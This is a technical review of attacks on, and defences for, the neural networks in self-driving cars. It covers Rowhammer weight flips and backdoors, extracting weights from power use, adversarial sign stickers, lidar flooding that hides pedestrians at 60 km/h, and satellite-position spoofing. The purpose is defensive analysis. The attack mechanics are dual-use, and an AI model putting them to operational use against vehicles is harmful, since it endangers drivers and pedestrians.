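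| GPUThor | same graphics card | the same; with ECC on, also which cells flip together | GDDR6, ECC off and on |
| CoarseHammer | same processor, while the model loads | network layout, but not the weights | DDR4 |

In a car, such a program might be malware that entered through the head unit, or a compromised program from a supplier. In a central computer, where many programs share the accelerator's memory, a flaw in a minor program could give an attacker access to memory next to the weights. Running third-party apps on a separate chip with its own memory would remove that route.

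### What is known about car memory

Cars often use LPDDR memory. Micron sells LPDDR4 and LPDDR5 developed to the strictest level of ISO 26262 for safety-critical systems. That standard covers accidental failures, so compliance alone does not show that a chip resists Rowhammer.

A short search found no published Rowhammer test on automotive-grade memory. The closest evidence comes from ordinary LPDDR4 chips. In laboratory tests, *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) found that these chips had a much larger share of data words with two or three flips than DDR3 or DDR4 chips. The chips' built-in error correction corrects single flips but not several in the same word, and it sometimes corrupts another bit. The tests accessed the chips more directly than a program in a car could, so they show that the cells are vulnerable but not that an attack on a car would work.

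Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used the graphics unit built into a phone-type processor to target LPDDR memory. The chips in driving computers have a similar layout, in which processors and accelerators share one memory.

Newer memory is not necessarily safe. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes an attack called Phoenix that got past DDR5's built-in defence on a standard desktop computer. CHIPS Alliance's *Versatile SO-DIMM (LP)DDR5 Rowhammer testing platform* describes open hardware for testing LPDDR5, which carmakers and their suppliers could use to test their own parts.

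### Preventing flips

A computer can keep programs' data physically apart in memory, so that one program's rows are never next to another's. Abumandour and colleagues expect two systems that do this, Citadel and ZebRAM, to stop any Rowhammer attack between programs. Citadel uses an average of 7.2% of the memory, while ZebRAM, which leaves empty guard rows between data rows, can use up to 50%. In a chip with 24 gigabytes, Citadel would use about 1.7 gigabytes and ZebRAM up to 12, compared with 1.5 for ECC of the kind on the Nvidia cards. A driving computer could probably spare enough memory for Citadel or ECC, but not for ZebRAM.

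ECC can also help detect an attack, because a sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal it before it produces a double or triple error. The car could then hand control back to the driver. Lin and colleagues found that the error counter on their card became unreliable after a few thousand errors, so the software has to react early.

A more thorough solution is for the memory to count how often a program opens each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. The DDR5 standard now includes such counters, but carmakers cannot add them to the chips in cars already on the road.

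### Limiting the damage

Other defences try to keep the model working after bits flip. Range restriction limits intermediate results to the range seen in training, which helps when a flip produces a number like 10³⁸. When Abumandour and colleagues added it to their six networks, CoarseHammer succeeded as often as without it. Quantized networks already limit results to nearly the same range, and a badly wrong bias holds its results at the limit. Stricter limits for each part of a layer lowered the success rate on one network, ResNet50, from 89.8% to 66.5%, but it stayed above 96% on the other five.

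Aegis adds extra classifiers inside the network and picks one at random to give each answer, so a flip late in the network affects only some answers. Aegis had raised the number of flips needed by up to 38 times against an older attack that searches for the most damaging weights. Against CoarseHammer, it raised the typical number for ResNet18 only from four to six, because most of the targeted biases are near the start of the network and affect almost every classifier. Training the extra classifiers on CoarseHammer's own flips raised the number to ten, but 99% of runs still ended in random guessing.

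### Checking weights while the car drives

Run-time checks test whether the weights in memory have changed, most simply by computing a hash or checksum. To save time, many published checks cover only the weights an attacker would most likely choose. RADAR protects the top bits of 8-bit weights, HASHTAG hashes the layers where a flip would do the most damage, and NeuroPots plants decoy weights and checks those.

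CoarseHammer changes none of these, so Abumandour and colleagues argue that such checks would miss it. They did not test their attack against any of the three. The weakness they describe is in what the methods check, and a designer could extend the same methods to the biases.

*SANAI* (2026) embeds its check in the weights, which changes them slightly. It compares two designs, each with 70,192 deliberate flips. One design detected every flip. The other detected flips in most of the higher bits but missed many in the lower ones, where flips hardly affect accuracy. It also missed every flip of the top bit, because changing a weight by exactly 128 steps leaves the value it checks unchanged. A different setting detects those flips but halves detection in the next two bits. A manufacturer that chooses a check for its speed therefore needs to test it on every bit position.

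*BARE-AI* (2026) uses monitors built into the accelerator, with a signature for each layer, and doesn't alter the weights. It reports detecting up to 98% of attacks on image networks, and the method can locate and repair the damage without retraining. The paper describes the extra energy, chip area and time as modest, but a carmaker would have to choose such an accelerator before production.

### A time budget for the checks

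A plain software check of the whole model is practical if the model is small. The following estimates assume that one processor core can check 1 gigabyte per second, that the camera delivers 30 frames per second, and that the computer spreads the work evenly over the frames. The real speed depends on the processor and the type of check.

| What the car checks | Amount of data | How often | Time per frame |
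|---|---|---|---|
| a whole model the size of ResNet18 | 11.2 MB | every second | 0.4 ms |
| a whole model with a billion 8-bit weights | 1 GB | every second | 33 ms |
| the same billion-weight model | 1 GB | every minute | 0.6 ms |
| ResNet18's high-precision numbers | 22 KB | every frame | 0.02 ms |
| a billion-weight model's high-precision numbers | 0.4 MB | every frame | 0.4 ms |
| the last layer of the traffic sign network | 88 KB | every frame | 0.09 ms |

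Checking the small model's 11.2 megabytes takes 11.2 milliseconds, or about 0.4 milliseconds per frame when spread over 30 frames. That is less than 1% of the 54 milliseconds that the Sony Honda computer has to spare. Checking the billion-weight model every second would occupy the whole core.

Checking less often leaves more time for an attack. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can flip a bit between two checks. The flipped bit normally stays wrong until something rewrites it, so the next check should find it. By then, a car on a motorway could have travelled about 30 metres if the checks are a second apart, or 1.8 kilometres if they are a minute apart.

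The car could therefore check the most fragile numbers on every frame and the rest less often. The table assumes that high-precision numbers make up 0.2% of ResNet18, the lowest share among the six networks, and 0.04% of the billion-weight model, the upper limit for the four language models that Abumandour and colleagues tested. Such a check appears to improve protection with little extra computation, but this is an inference from those figures, as Abumandour and colleagues did not test it.

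The table includes the sign network's last layer because OneFlip changes a weight there. Checking that layer on every frame would leave the attack only a fraction of a second to work. Attackers could target other layers instead, so the slower check of the whole model would still be necessary.

The computer should keep the expected checksums and a spare copy of the fragile numbers in on-chip memory, where Rowhammer on the DRAM cannot reach them. If a check fails, the computer can restore the numbers from the spare copy before the next frame. An accelerator with 22 kilobytes of free on-chip memory could read ResNet18's biases directly from that copy, so a flip in DRAM would not affect them.

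## Running part of a model in secure memory

The single-bit backdoor attack OneFlip requires the model's exact weights, and stolen weights also make adversarial inputs much easier to create. An attacker who extracts the weights from one car can prepare an attack offline and use it on every car with the same model. Manufacturers can make the weights harder to extract by running some or all of the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot access.

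### What stolen weights make possible

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect its output. They change the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, and repeat until the output is wrong. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes an attacker who does this in a driving simulator to design a pattern for a vehicle's bodywork, then prints the pattern and puts it on a real vehicle so that other cars fail to detect it. The attacker needs no access to those cars to print and apply the pattern.

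An attacker without the weights has to prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one, which it sometimes does. The 3D objects in *Agent-OBJ* (2026) fool both a camera detector and a detector that combines several sensors. With a different camera detector, the same object still fooled both detectors in 53.7% of cases.

Other attacks transfer poorly. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four driving planners and found almost no transfer between families of planner and only partial transfer within one family. In a study of satellite images, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), attacks succeeded 88% of the time on the original model but averaged 4% on others. The highest rate between two different models was 27%, and both used the same type of encoder, the part of a network that extracts features from an image.

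Published success rates can also be too high. Common tests allow fairly large changes to the image and count any wrong answer as a success. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found much less transfer under stricter rules.

Attackers can improve their chances by preparing one attack against several models at once, as Hu (2026) proposes for printed patches that fool driving detectors. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) applies a similar method to cars that share sensor data. Its attack lowered the accuracy of five unfamiliar models by 0.18 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

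The real weights therefore give an attacker a considerable advantage, especially if the carmaker's model does not resemble any public one.

### Why a whole model rarely fits in a TEE

Many embedded chips use Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world and a secure world. *FlexServe* (2026) explains that TrustZone can protect only a few regions of memory, for example eight, and that each must be one continuous block. Manufacturers usually have the device reserve only a small amount of memory at startup, because ordinary programs cannot use the reserved memory.

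On a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobby computer, the open-source secure system OP-TEE leaves about 30 megabytes for trusted programs by default. The image-recognition network ResNet18 would fit, since its 8-bit weights take up 11.2 megabytes. A network with a billion 8-bit weights would need more than 30 times the available memory.

Speed is a bigger problem, because the secure world often has no access to the AI accelerator. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times for running a whole model in a TEE. At that rate, a network that normally takes 30 milliseconds would need 1.5 seconds. Moon, Kim and colleagues point out that giving the TEE an accelerator can require substantial changes to the chip maker's closed-source software.

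*TEE-X* (2026) reduces the memory problem for large vision models on an Nvidia board. The ordinary operating system places an image in shared memory and passes its address to a trusted program. The program keeps the compressed weights and all intermediate results in secure memory, and writes only the final output back to shared memory. It uses the processor's vector instructions, which perform the same calculation on several numbers at once. Switching between the ordinary system and the trusted program may require saving extra processor state, so the design switches as rarely as possible.

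Some newer designs include the accelerator in the protected area. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security on mobile devices, describes one called TZ-LLM that protects a whole language model this way. The protection adds 5.2% to 28.3% to the time needed to produce the first piece of an answer, and 1.3% to 4.9% for later pieces. With the same overhead, a driving network that takes 30 milliseconds to run would take at most about 38, which fits within the 54 milliseconds that the Sony Honda computer has to spare. Nobody has shown that a driving network would behave the same way, but the overhead seems low enough that carmakers should ask for this feature when they choose a chip.

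Another approach is to trust the accelerator chip and encrypt everything it stores in outside memory. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) describes the usual method. A circuit combines a secret key with the memory address and a version number to produce a random-looking mask, which it adds to the data. The circuit can compute the mask while the data is on its way from memory, which hides some of the delay. A message authentication code reveals any change to the data, which would include weights altered by Rowhammer, and the version number prevents an attacker from restoring old data.

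Moon and colleagues propose virtualization instead, in which a small program called a hypervisor keeps other programs apart. Cars already use hypervisors, and Nvidia's version for its DRIVE AGX Orin driving chip received a security certificate in February 2026. *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) states that the evaluators found no exploitable vulnerability in three weeks of penetration testing. They ran only logical tests in that time, so the result is little evidence that the software would resist an attacker who measures the chip's power use or glitches its voltage.

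### Choosing which layers to hide

If the whole model does not fit, engineers can put part of it in the TEE and run the rest on the ordinary accelerator. *DarkneTZ* (2020) places selected layers, typically the last few, in TrustZone to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular example was in the training data. Experiments had suggested that the last layers leak most of this information.

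Keeping only some layers in secure memory does not keep the model secret. Companies often start from a public network and train it further on their own data. An attacker can download the same public network, use its layers in place of the protected ones, and copy the exposed layers from the car. The result is already close to the private model, and a little training on the outputs of the car's model brings it closer.

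Li and colleagues tested this attack on five kinds of partition, which hid the first layers, middle layers, last layers, largest weights or non-linear steps. The attacker could make fewer queries than 1% of the size of the training set. The stolen copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made when the TEE hid the whole model. With no protection, they were 4.57 times as accurate, so the weakest partitions barely protected the model.

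Training a network before dividing it spreads private information through the whole network, so TEESlice divides it first. It leaves a public network unchanged on the accelerator and adds small private parts, which engineers train on their own data and run in the TEE. Pruning then shrinks the private parts for as long as the model stays accurate enough. Li and colleagues report the same protection against theft as hiding the whole model, with about a tenth of the computation and no measurable loss of accuracy.

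In a car, the public network may also help an attacker create adversarial inputs, even if the private parts stay secret. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tested printed patterns on OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. The robot completed 69% of its tasks without a patch and 49% with a random one. Patches prepared on the public model that OpenVLA descends from lowered the completion rate to between 33% and 41%, while patches from an unrelated model had little more effect than random ones. Li and colleagues tested theft and membership inference, so their results do not rule out this kind of attack on TEESlice.

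They also exclude physical attacks on the TEE, arguing that these may cost more than they are worth. That is doubtful for cars, since the glitch on Tesla's older Autopilot computer cost little. Attackers can also cause some hardware faults without physical access. Oesch and colleagues cite CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, which used a processor's own power controls to break TrustZone and Intel's SGX.

### Verifying a computation without hiding the weights

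Slalom uses a TEE for a different purpose. It sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted accelerator and checks the answers. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying a table of inputs *X* by a table of weights *W* to get *Y* = *XW*. To check the result, the TEE chooses a secret list of random numbers *s* and tests whether

*Ys* = *X*(*Ws*).

A correct *Y* always passes, and a wrong one almost always fails. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, computing *Y* directly takes a billion multiplications. The check takes two million, plus another million to compute *Ws* in advance.

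Slalom can also hide the inputs. *From Models to Services* (2026) explains that the TEE adds random numbers *R* to the inputs *X* and sends *X* + *R* to the accelerator. The accelerator multiplies this by the layer's weights *W* and returns (*X* + *R*)*W*. The TEE then subtracts *RW*, which it computed beforehand, to recover *XW*. Each *R* is safe to use only once, and computing *RW* takes as much work as the original layer. A car that processes ten frames a second would need 36,000 sets of random numbers for an hour's drive.

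Slalom doesn't hide *W*, because the accelerator needs the weights to do the multiplication. It suits a cloud customer who wants to keep pictures private from the server's owner, but a thief with a car's computer can supply their own pictures and wants the weights. The check could still help protect a car's model against tampering, because a TEE that computes *Ws* from clean weights will detect when the accelerator uses altered ones.

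| Design | Runs in the TEE | Runs outside | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in a TEE | everything | nothing | weights and results | up to 50 times slower without an accelerator |
| DarkneTZ | selected layers, typically the last | the other layers | membership of the training data | exposed layers help to rebuild the model |
| Slalom | non-linear steps and checks | multiplications | results and inputs | the accelerator sees the weights |
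| TEESlice | small private parts | public network | private weights | needs a suitable public network and special training |

### Reading weights from power use

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it processes. When a circuit's stored value changes from 0110 to 0101, two bits change; when it changes to 1001, all four do, which takes a little more power. The chip's radio emissions vary in a similar way. An attacker can use these variations to recover weights even if no software can read them:

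1. The attacker gives the network thousands of known images and measures the power use each time.
2. For every possible value of one weight, they calculate how many bits would change with each image.
3. They keep the value whose predictions best match the measurements, and then use it to work out the next weight.

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack to test how well it works on complete, trained networks. They assumed the attacker knew the network's layout and could measure without noise. For comparison, they simulated an attack on AES, a standard encryption method.

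| Target | Measurements needed without noise |
|---|---|
| AES key | fewer than 10 |
| 8-layer image network | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, 21 layers | more than 200,000 |

For the networks, the table shows how many measurements produce a copy that classifies images about as accurately as the original. An exact copy is much harder to make, and even 150,000 measurements did not recover every weight of the smallest network.

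Rounding is one reason the weights are hard to recover. In the 16-bit format the team used, the numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If a running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 8, so the attacker cannot tell which of the two weights produced the result. Weights in deeper layers are even harder to recover because the inputs to those layers vary less from one image to the next.

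Realistic noise makes the attack far less effective. With 12.24 million measurements and a noise level matched to earlier experiments on real hardware, the attack recovered 34% of the weights in the first layer of another network and under 2% of those in the second layer. At 30 frames a second, collecting that many measurements would take nearly five days.

But Qaiss and colleagues showed that an approximate copy is good enough to create adversarial inputs. Even recovering only the first few layers helps, because the attacker can train the rest. The results may also understate the risk for cars, whose models often use 8-bit whole numbers. The team did not test such networks and suggests that they might be easier to attack. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and adding whole numbers does not cause the same rounding.

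The AES result suggests that engineers should first protect the circuit that decrypts the weights, because an attacker who can recover its key does not need to work through the network layer by layer.

### Masking and shuffling

Masking makes power measurements less informative by splitting each secret number into random parts. Suppose a chip counts from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0. It can store the weight 5 as 173 and 88, because these add to 261, which wraps around to 5. To multiply the weight by 3, the chip multiplies each part separately and gets 7 and 8 after wrapping, which add to 15. It chooses new random parts each time, so neither part alone reveals anything about the weight.

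Other steps are harder to mask, such as ReLU, a function many networks use to replace negative numbers with zero. One part of a masked number isn't enough to determine whether the whole number is negative, so the chip needs a more complicated circuit to check the sign without recombining the parts. Masking also has to cover data on its way to and from memory.

Oesch and colleagues cite masked neural-network designs by Dubey and colleagues that multiplied the product of chip area and delay by 4.7 to 5.4. If a carmaker kept the chip the same size, the whole increase would be in delay, and a 30-millisecond network would take 141 to 162 milliseconds. The additional 111 to 132 milliseconds would be at least twice the time the Sony Honda computer has to spare. Masking only the decryption circuit should add much less area and delay, because that circuit is a small part of the chip.

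Shuffling, in which the chip performs operations in a random order, adds less overhead. If the chip shuffles 16 multiplications, the one the attacker is targeting has a one in 16 chance of happening at any given moment. The attacker then needs roughly 256 times as many measurements, or about 16 times as many if they add up the power used over all 16 moments.

However, the shuffled order can leak. Oesch and colleagues cite BlackJack and a later attack that recovered the random order from power measurements. An attacker who knows the order can put the operations back in sequence, so the random-number generator and the circuit that sets the order need protection too.

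Engineers have to build most of these defences into the chip. *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Machine Learning Systems Made Open-Source* (Tahoori, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) criticises designers of AI hardware for still treating model theft and side-channel leakage as an afterthought.

### Rearranging a network without changing its output

A car could also regularly change the weights without changing the network's answers. It can reorder the neurons in a layer, as long as the next layer uses the same order. With ReLU, it can also multiply a neuron's weights by a positive number *d* and divide the next layer's weights for that neuron's output by *d*.

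For example, two neurons, A and B, have the inputs 3 and 1. In the first row of the table, neuron A computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 + 0 = 5, and the next layer multiplies this by 3. The new version swaps the neurons, doubles B and halves A.

| Neuron | Input weights | Bias | Result | Weight in next layer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original A | 2 and −1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Original B | −1 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
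| New first neuron (B doubled) | −2 and 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| New second neuron (A halved) | 1 and −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 6 | 15 |

Both versions produce 23, although every weight is different. For a whole layer with weights *W* and biases *b*, followed by a layer with weights *V*, Oesch and colleagues write the change as

*W*′ = *DPW*, *b*′ = *DPb*, *V*′ = *VP*ᵀ*D*⁻¹,

where *P* changes the order and *D* contains the positive multipliers.

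An attacker who measures power use usually has to combine many measurements of the same calculation. If the weights keep changing, those measurements no longer match. How much this helps depends on how often the car changes the weights. If it changes them only at each start, an attacker can still measure 36,000 frames with the same weights in an hour's drive at ten frames a second. Changing them before every frame takes time and memory.

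The method gives no protection once an attacker has a complete copy, because the rearranged network works exactly as well as the original. Adversarial inputs also work on both networks. The power measurements still contain some information useful to an attacker, because positive multipliers do not change a weight's sign or which neurons are active.

Some networks are difficult to rearrange. Quantized weights may round differently after scaling, and the scaling step does not work with functions such as GELU and sigmoid. If a network has connections that skip layers, the car has to make matching changes in every affected place. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method adds anything to masking and shuffling.

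### Locks and watermarks

A manufacturer can also try to make a stolen copy useless by using a hardware-locked model, which gives correct answers only with a secret key stored in the device. But Oesch and colleagues cite an attack on one such scheme, HPNN, that recovered information about the key from the locked weights and the model's answers, without reading the key from the hardware.

Watermarks help prove where a stolen model came from. The manufacturer can hide a pattern in the weights or train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. A mark shared by the whole fleet identifies the manufacturer, and a different mark in each car could identify the car the model was taken from. Watermarks don't prevent someone from using a stolen copy in private to prepare an attack.

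### Giving cars different models

If cars ran different models, weights stolen from one might be less useful against the others. Suppose a fleet has *M* models, each in the same number of cars, and an attacker steals *k* of them. Let *a* be the attack's success rate on the stolen models and *t* its success rate on the rest. The average success rate across the fleet is

*F* = (*ka* + (*M* − *k*)*t*) / *M*.

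With the rates from the satellite study (*a* = 88%, *t* = 4%), *F* after one theft is about 12% if the cars run ten different models, compared with 88% if they all run the same one. With ten models, *F* rises to about 29% after three thefts. But if attacks transfer half the time, it is 54% after just one. An attacker with several stolen models can also prepare an attack against all of them together, which may increase *t*.

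The benefit depends on how different the models are. The easiest way to vary them is to retrain the same network from different random starting weights, but adversarial inputs often transfer between such networks. The results on shared encoders and common ancestors suggest that a manufacturer would need to use different architectures and start from different public models. Even then, models trained on the same poisoned data could share a backdoor.

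Each model also needs its own safety tests. A manufacturer with ten models and a new release every two weeks would have to validate about 260 versions a year and investigate any fault in each one. A separate model for each of a million cars would be impossible to test thoroughly. Every model also has to be robust by itself, because diversity does not protect the cars that run a stolen model.

Researchers have trained groups of networks to have different weaknesses, mainly so that the networks can correct each other's mistakes when they work together. Oesch and colleagues say it is unclear whether this helps when each car runs only one member of the group. They propose extracting one or more models, building attacks from them, and measuring how often the attacks succeed on devices the attacker has not seen. This should show how the protection changes as the attacker captures more devices.

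## Altered road signs and spoofed lidar

Attackers who never obtain a car's weights can still change what its sensors receive. They might put a sticker on a sign, aim a laser at a lidar or broadcast a false satellite signal. Cryptography does little to stop them. A camera can sign every frame, but if there is a sticker on the sign, the signature only confirms an accurate picture of a sign with a sticker on it. (Signatures do help against changes to data after it leaves the sensor.)

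Cryptographic methods can help when the source of a signal can mark or sign it, but no such method exists for daylight reflected off a road sign. A lidar emits its own light, so it can mark its pulses and check the echoes for the mark. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages, which stops attackers from inventing messages but not from rebroadcasting genuine ones after a delay.

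### Stickers on signs, tested on four cars

Researchers usually test a sign attack by printing a pattern, filming it from several distances and counting the frames in which a detector misses the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) went further and reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from a list of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which result belonged to which car.

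The researchers tried to hide signs with three published sticker attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. They prepared each attack on two public detectors and tested each version on five pairs of car and sign, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove each combination three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure.

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) hid the sign, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. Both worked every time, and both affected the same car's stop-sign recognition. That car still recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

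### How remembering a sign changes the odds

Wang and colleagues found one possible reason for the low rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had stored the sign and its position, and acted as if it were still there.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach. To fake a sign, it has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of *m* periods, each long enough for the car to register a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability *x*. Then

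P(hidden) = *x*ᵐ and P(faked) = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ.

With *x* = 50% and *m* = 5, an attacker succeeds in hiding a sign 3% of the time and in faking one 97% of the time.

The last two columns of this table come from tests on six public detectors for which nobody had designed the attacks.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | Average success per frame | Estimated success with sign memory |
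|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Another version of SIB makes detectors register a sign that does not exist. Its estimated success rate with sign memory was 64.2%. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the cars, so the rate remains a prediction.

The formulas assume that each period is independent, which is doubtful when the same sticker stays in the same light. Memory also cannot explain all the results, since the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car fooled by any attack had it. Differences between commercial and public detectors probably matter too.

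Some attacks on signs use light instead of stickers. Gupta and Passerone describe a mirror that reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80. They also describe LEDs whose flicker is invisible to people but adds stripes to the camera's picture, and patches that show up only under a car's headlights.

### From a fooled detector to a crash

A missed sign does not necessarily lead to a traffic violation, since many cars only display the sign to a driver who can also see the road. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces attacks from the sensor to their final effect and lists the conditions required for that effect to occur. For example, hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision only if the car relies mainly on lidar, the attack continues without interruption and the object is close.

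Spoofing a sensor may not fool the model that uses its data. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers gave Baidu's Apollo driving software false lidar points recorded from a real spoofing device. None of these first attempts made the software detect an obstacle, because a real car returns many more points over a much wider angle.

Other sensors may also compensate when the camera is attacked. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect in cars with several sensors, and that lidar was the more critical sensor to protect.

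### How lidar measures distance

A lidar emits a laser pulse and times its echo. If the echo returns after time *t*, the distance is

*d* = *ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds, and every additional 10 nanoseconds adds 1.5 metres. An attacker who sends a pulse into the lidar can therefore create a false point and set its distance by choosing when the pulse arrives.

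The simplest way to spoof a lidar is to record its pulse and send it back. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which this produced two ghost walls. A replayed pulse always arrives late, so it cannot create a point closer than the attacker's device. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) places a ghost car just in front of the victim, at 5 to 8 metres. To do this, the attacker has to predict the next pulse, which is possible with older lidars because they scan in a fixed rhythm.

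Attackers need less precise timing to hide a real object. They flood the lidar with pulses stronger than the real echoes, and the object's points disappear.

Many newer lidars have two features that manufacturers added to stop nearby lidars from disturbing each other. Random timing prevents an attacker from predicting the next pulse, which stops precisely placed ghosts but not flooding. Pulse coding, also called fingerprinting, appears to work by sending pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepting only echoes with the same gap. A flood then succeeds only when two false pulses happen to have the right gap between them. The chance of this is roughly

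*P* = min(1, *τ* / *T*),

where *τ* is the timing error the lidar tolerates and *T* is the time between false pulses. Halving *τ* forces the attacker to fire twice as fast, and a laser that fires faster overheats and loses power. A more complex code would be harder to match, but it needs more pulses. That means either more laser power, which eye safety limits, or weaker pulses with a shorter range.

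Neither feature is likely to help against ordinary mirrors, which Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used to deceive lidars in *Seeing is Deceiving*. The echo from a mirror is the lidar's own pulse, with the correct code, but it has travelled along a different path. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) uses electromagnetic interference instead of light to disturb the sensor's circuits.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

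Earlier physical attacks on lidar worked from at most 15 metres away, and none targeted a car approaching faster than 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that could follow an approaching lidar and aim at it from 110 metres away. Its parts cost about $2,300, not counting laboratory instruments.

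On a private road, researchers tried to hide a pedestrian from two newer lidars. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, compared with tests without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128 (coded pulses), no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
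| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. With the Livox sensor, the attack therefore hid the pedestrian until it was almost too late to stop.

The attack on the Hesai sensor used a faster flood, timed to when the lidar scanned the pedestrian. It worked at long range but had no measurable effect between 20 and 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack. Pulse coding seems to make the attack harder but not prevent it, though the comparison is not exact because each lidar used different detection software.

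Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car. When they flooded its lidar, it hit the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In another test, they created a ghost wall while the vehicle was driving at 15 km/h, and it stopped and stayed still for the rest of the attack. The vehicle had an older lidar with fixed pulse timing, and its software grouped nearby points into objects without a neural network. A better-trained model would not have prevented the crash, because most of the inflatable car's points were missing.

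The 60 km/h tests did not use a self-driving car, so the risk of a high-speed crash is an extrapolation. Before publishing, the researchers informed companies that use lidar, and they acknowledge that robotaxis may have their own defences.

### Striped patterns and covered sensors

Some cars and robots measure depth with a stereo camera, which compares the pictures from two lenses. If an object appears *s* pixels further to one side in one picture than in the other, its distance is

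*Z* = *fB* / *s*,

where *B* is the distance between the lenses and *f* is their focal length in pixels. Suppose *fB* is 300. A shift of 10 pixels then means 30 metres. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour, measure a shift of 15 pixels and place the object 20 metres away.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of it seem close enough to trigger braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Fences and other regular structures can cause the error without an attacker. The researchers changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and also modified the AI models.

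An attacker with physical access to the car may not need to put a pattern on the road. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes work from Munich in which special tape over the camera or lidar shifts the sensor's view. Regular cleaning and inspection could reveal the tape, although private owners rarely check their sensors.

### False satellite positions

Self-driving cars usually estimate their position by combining satellite positioning, motion sensors and a comparison of lidar scans with a stored map. Many use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the car's motion and then corrects it with each measurement. In simplified form,

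new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction).

The factor *K* is the weight the filter gives that measurement. If *K* is 0.1, a 1-metre error in the satellite position moves the estimate by 10 centimetres.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, showed that *K* for satellite positions rises when the car accelerates, which gives false positions more influence. Once the estimate has drifted far enough, the filter can reject the correct lidar position as an error and follow the false satellite position.

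They timed their attacks to periods of acceleration or steady cruising, and compared them with an older method, FusionRipper, by running recorded drives through Apollo's positioning software. Their attack shifted the estimated position far enough to send a car off the road in 82% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for FusionRipper, and into the opposite lane in 73.5%, compared with 45.5%. The off-road shift took 16.6 seconds on average.

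A real vehicle running Apollo also hit the kerb, at no more than 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h). For legal reasons, the researchers put the false positions directly into the software instead of broadcasting false signals. The test therefore left out the satellite receiver, which might have rejected some of those signals.

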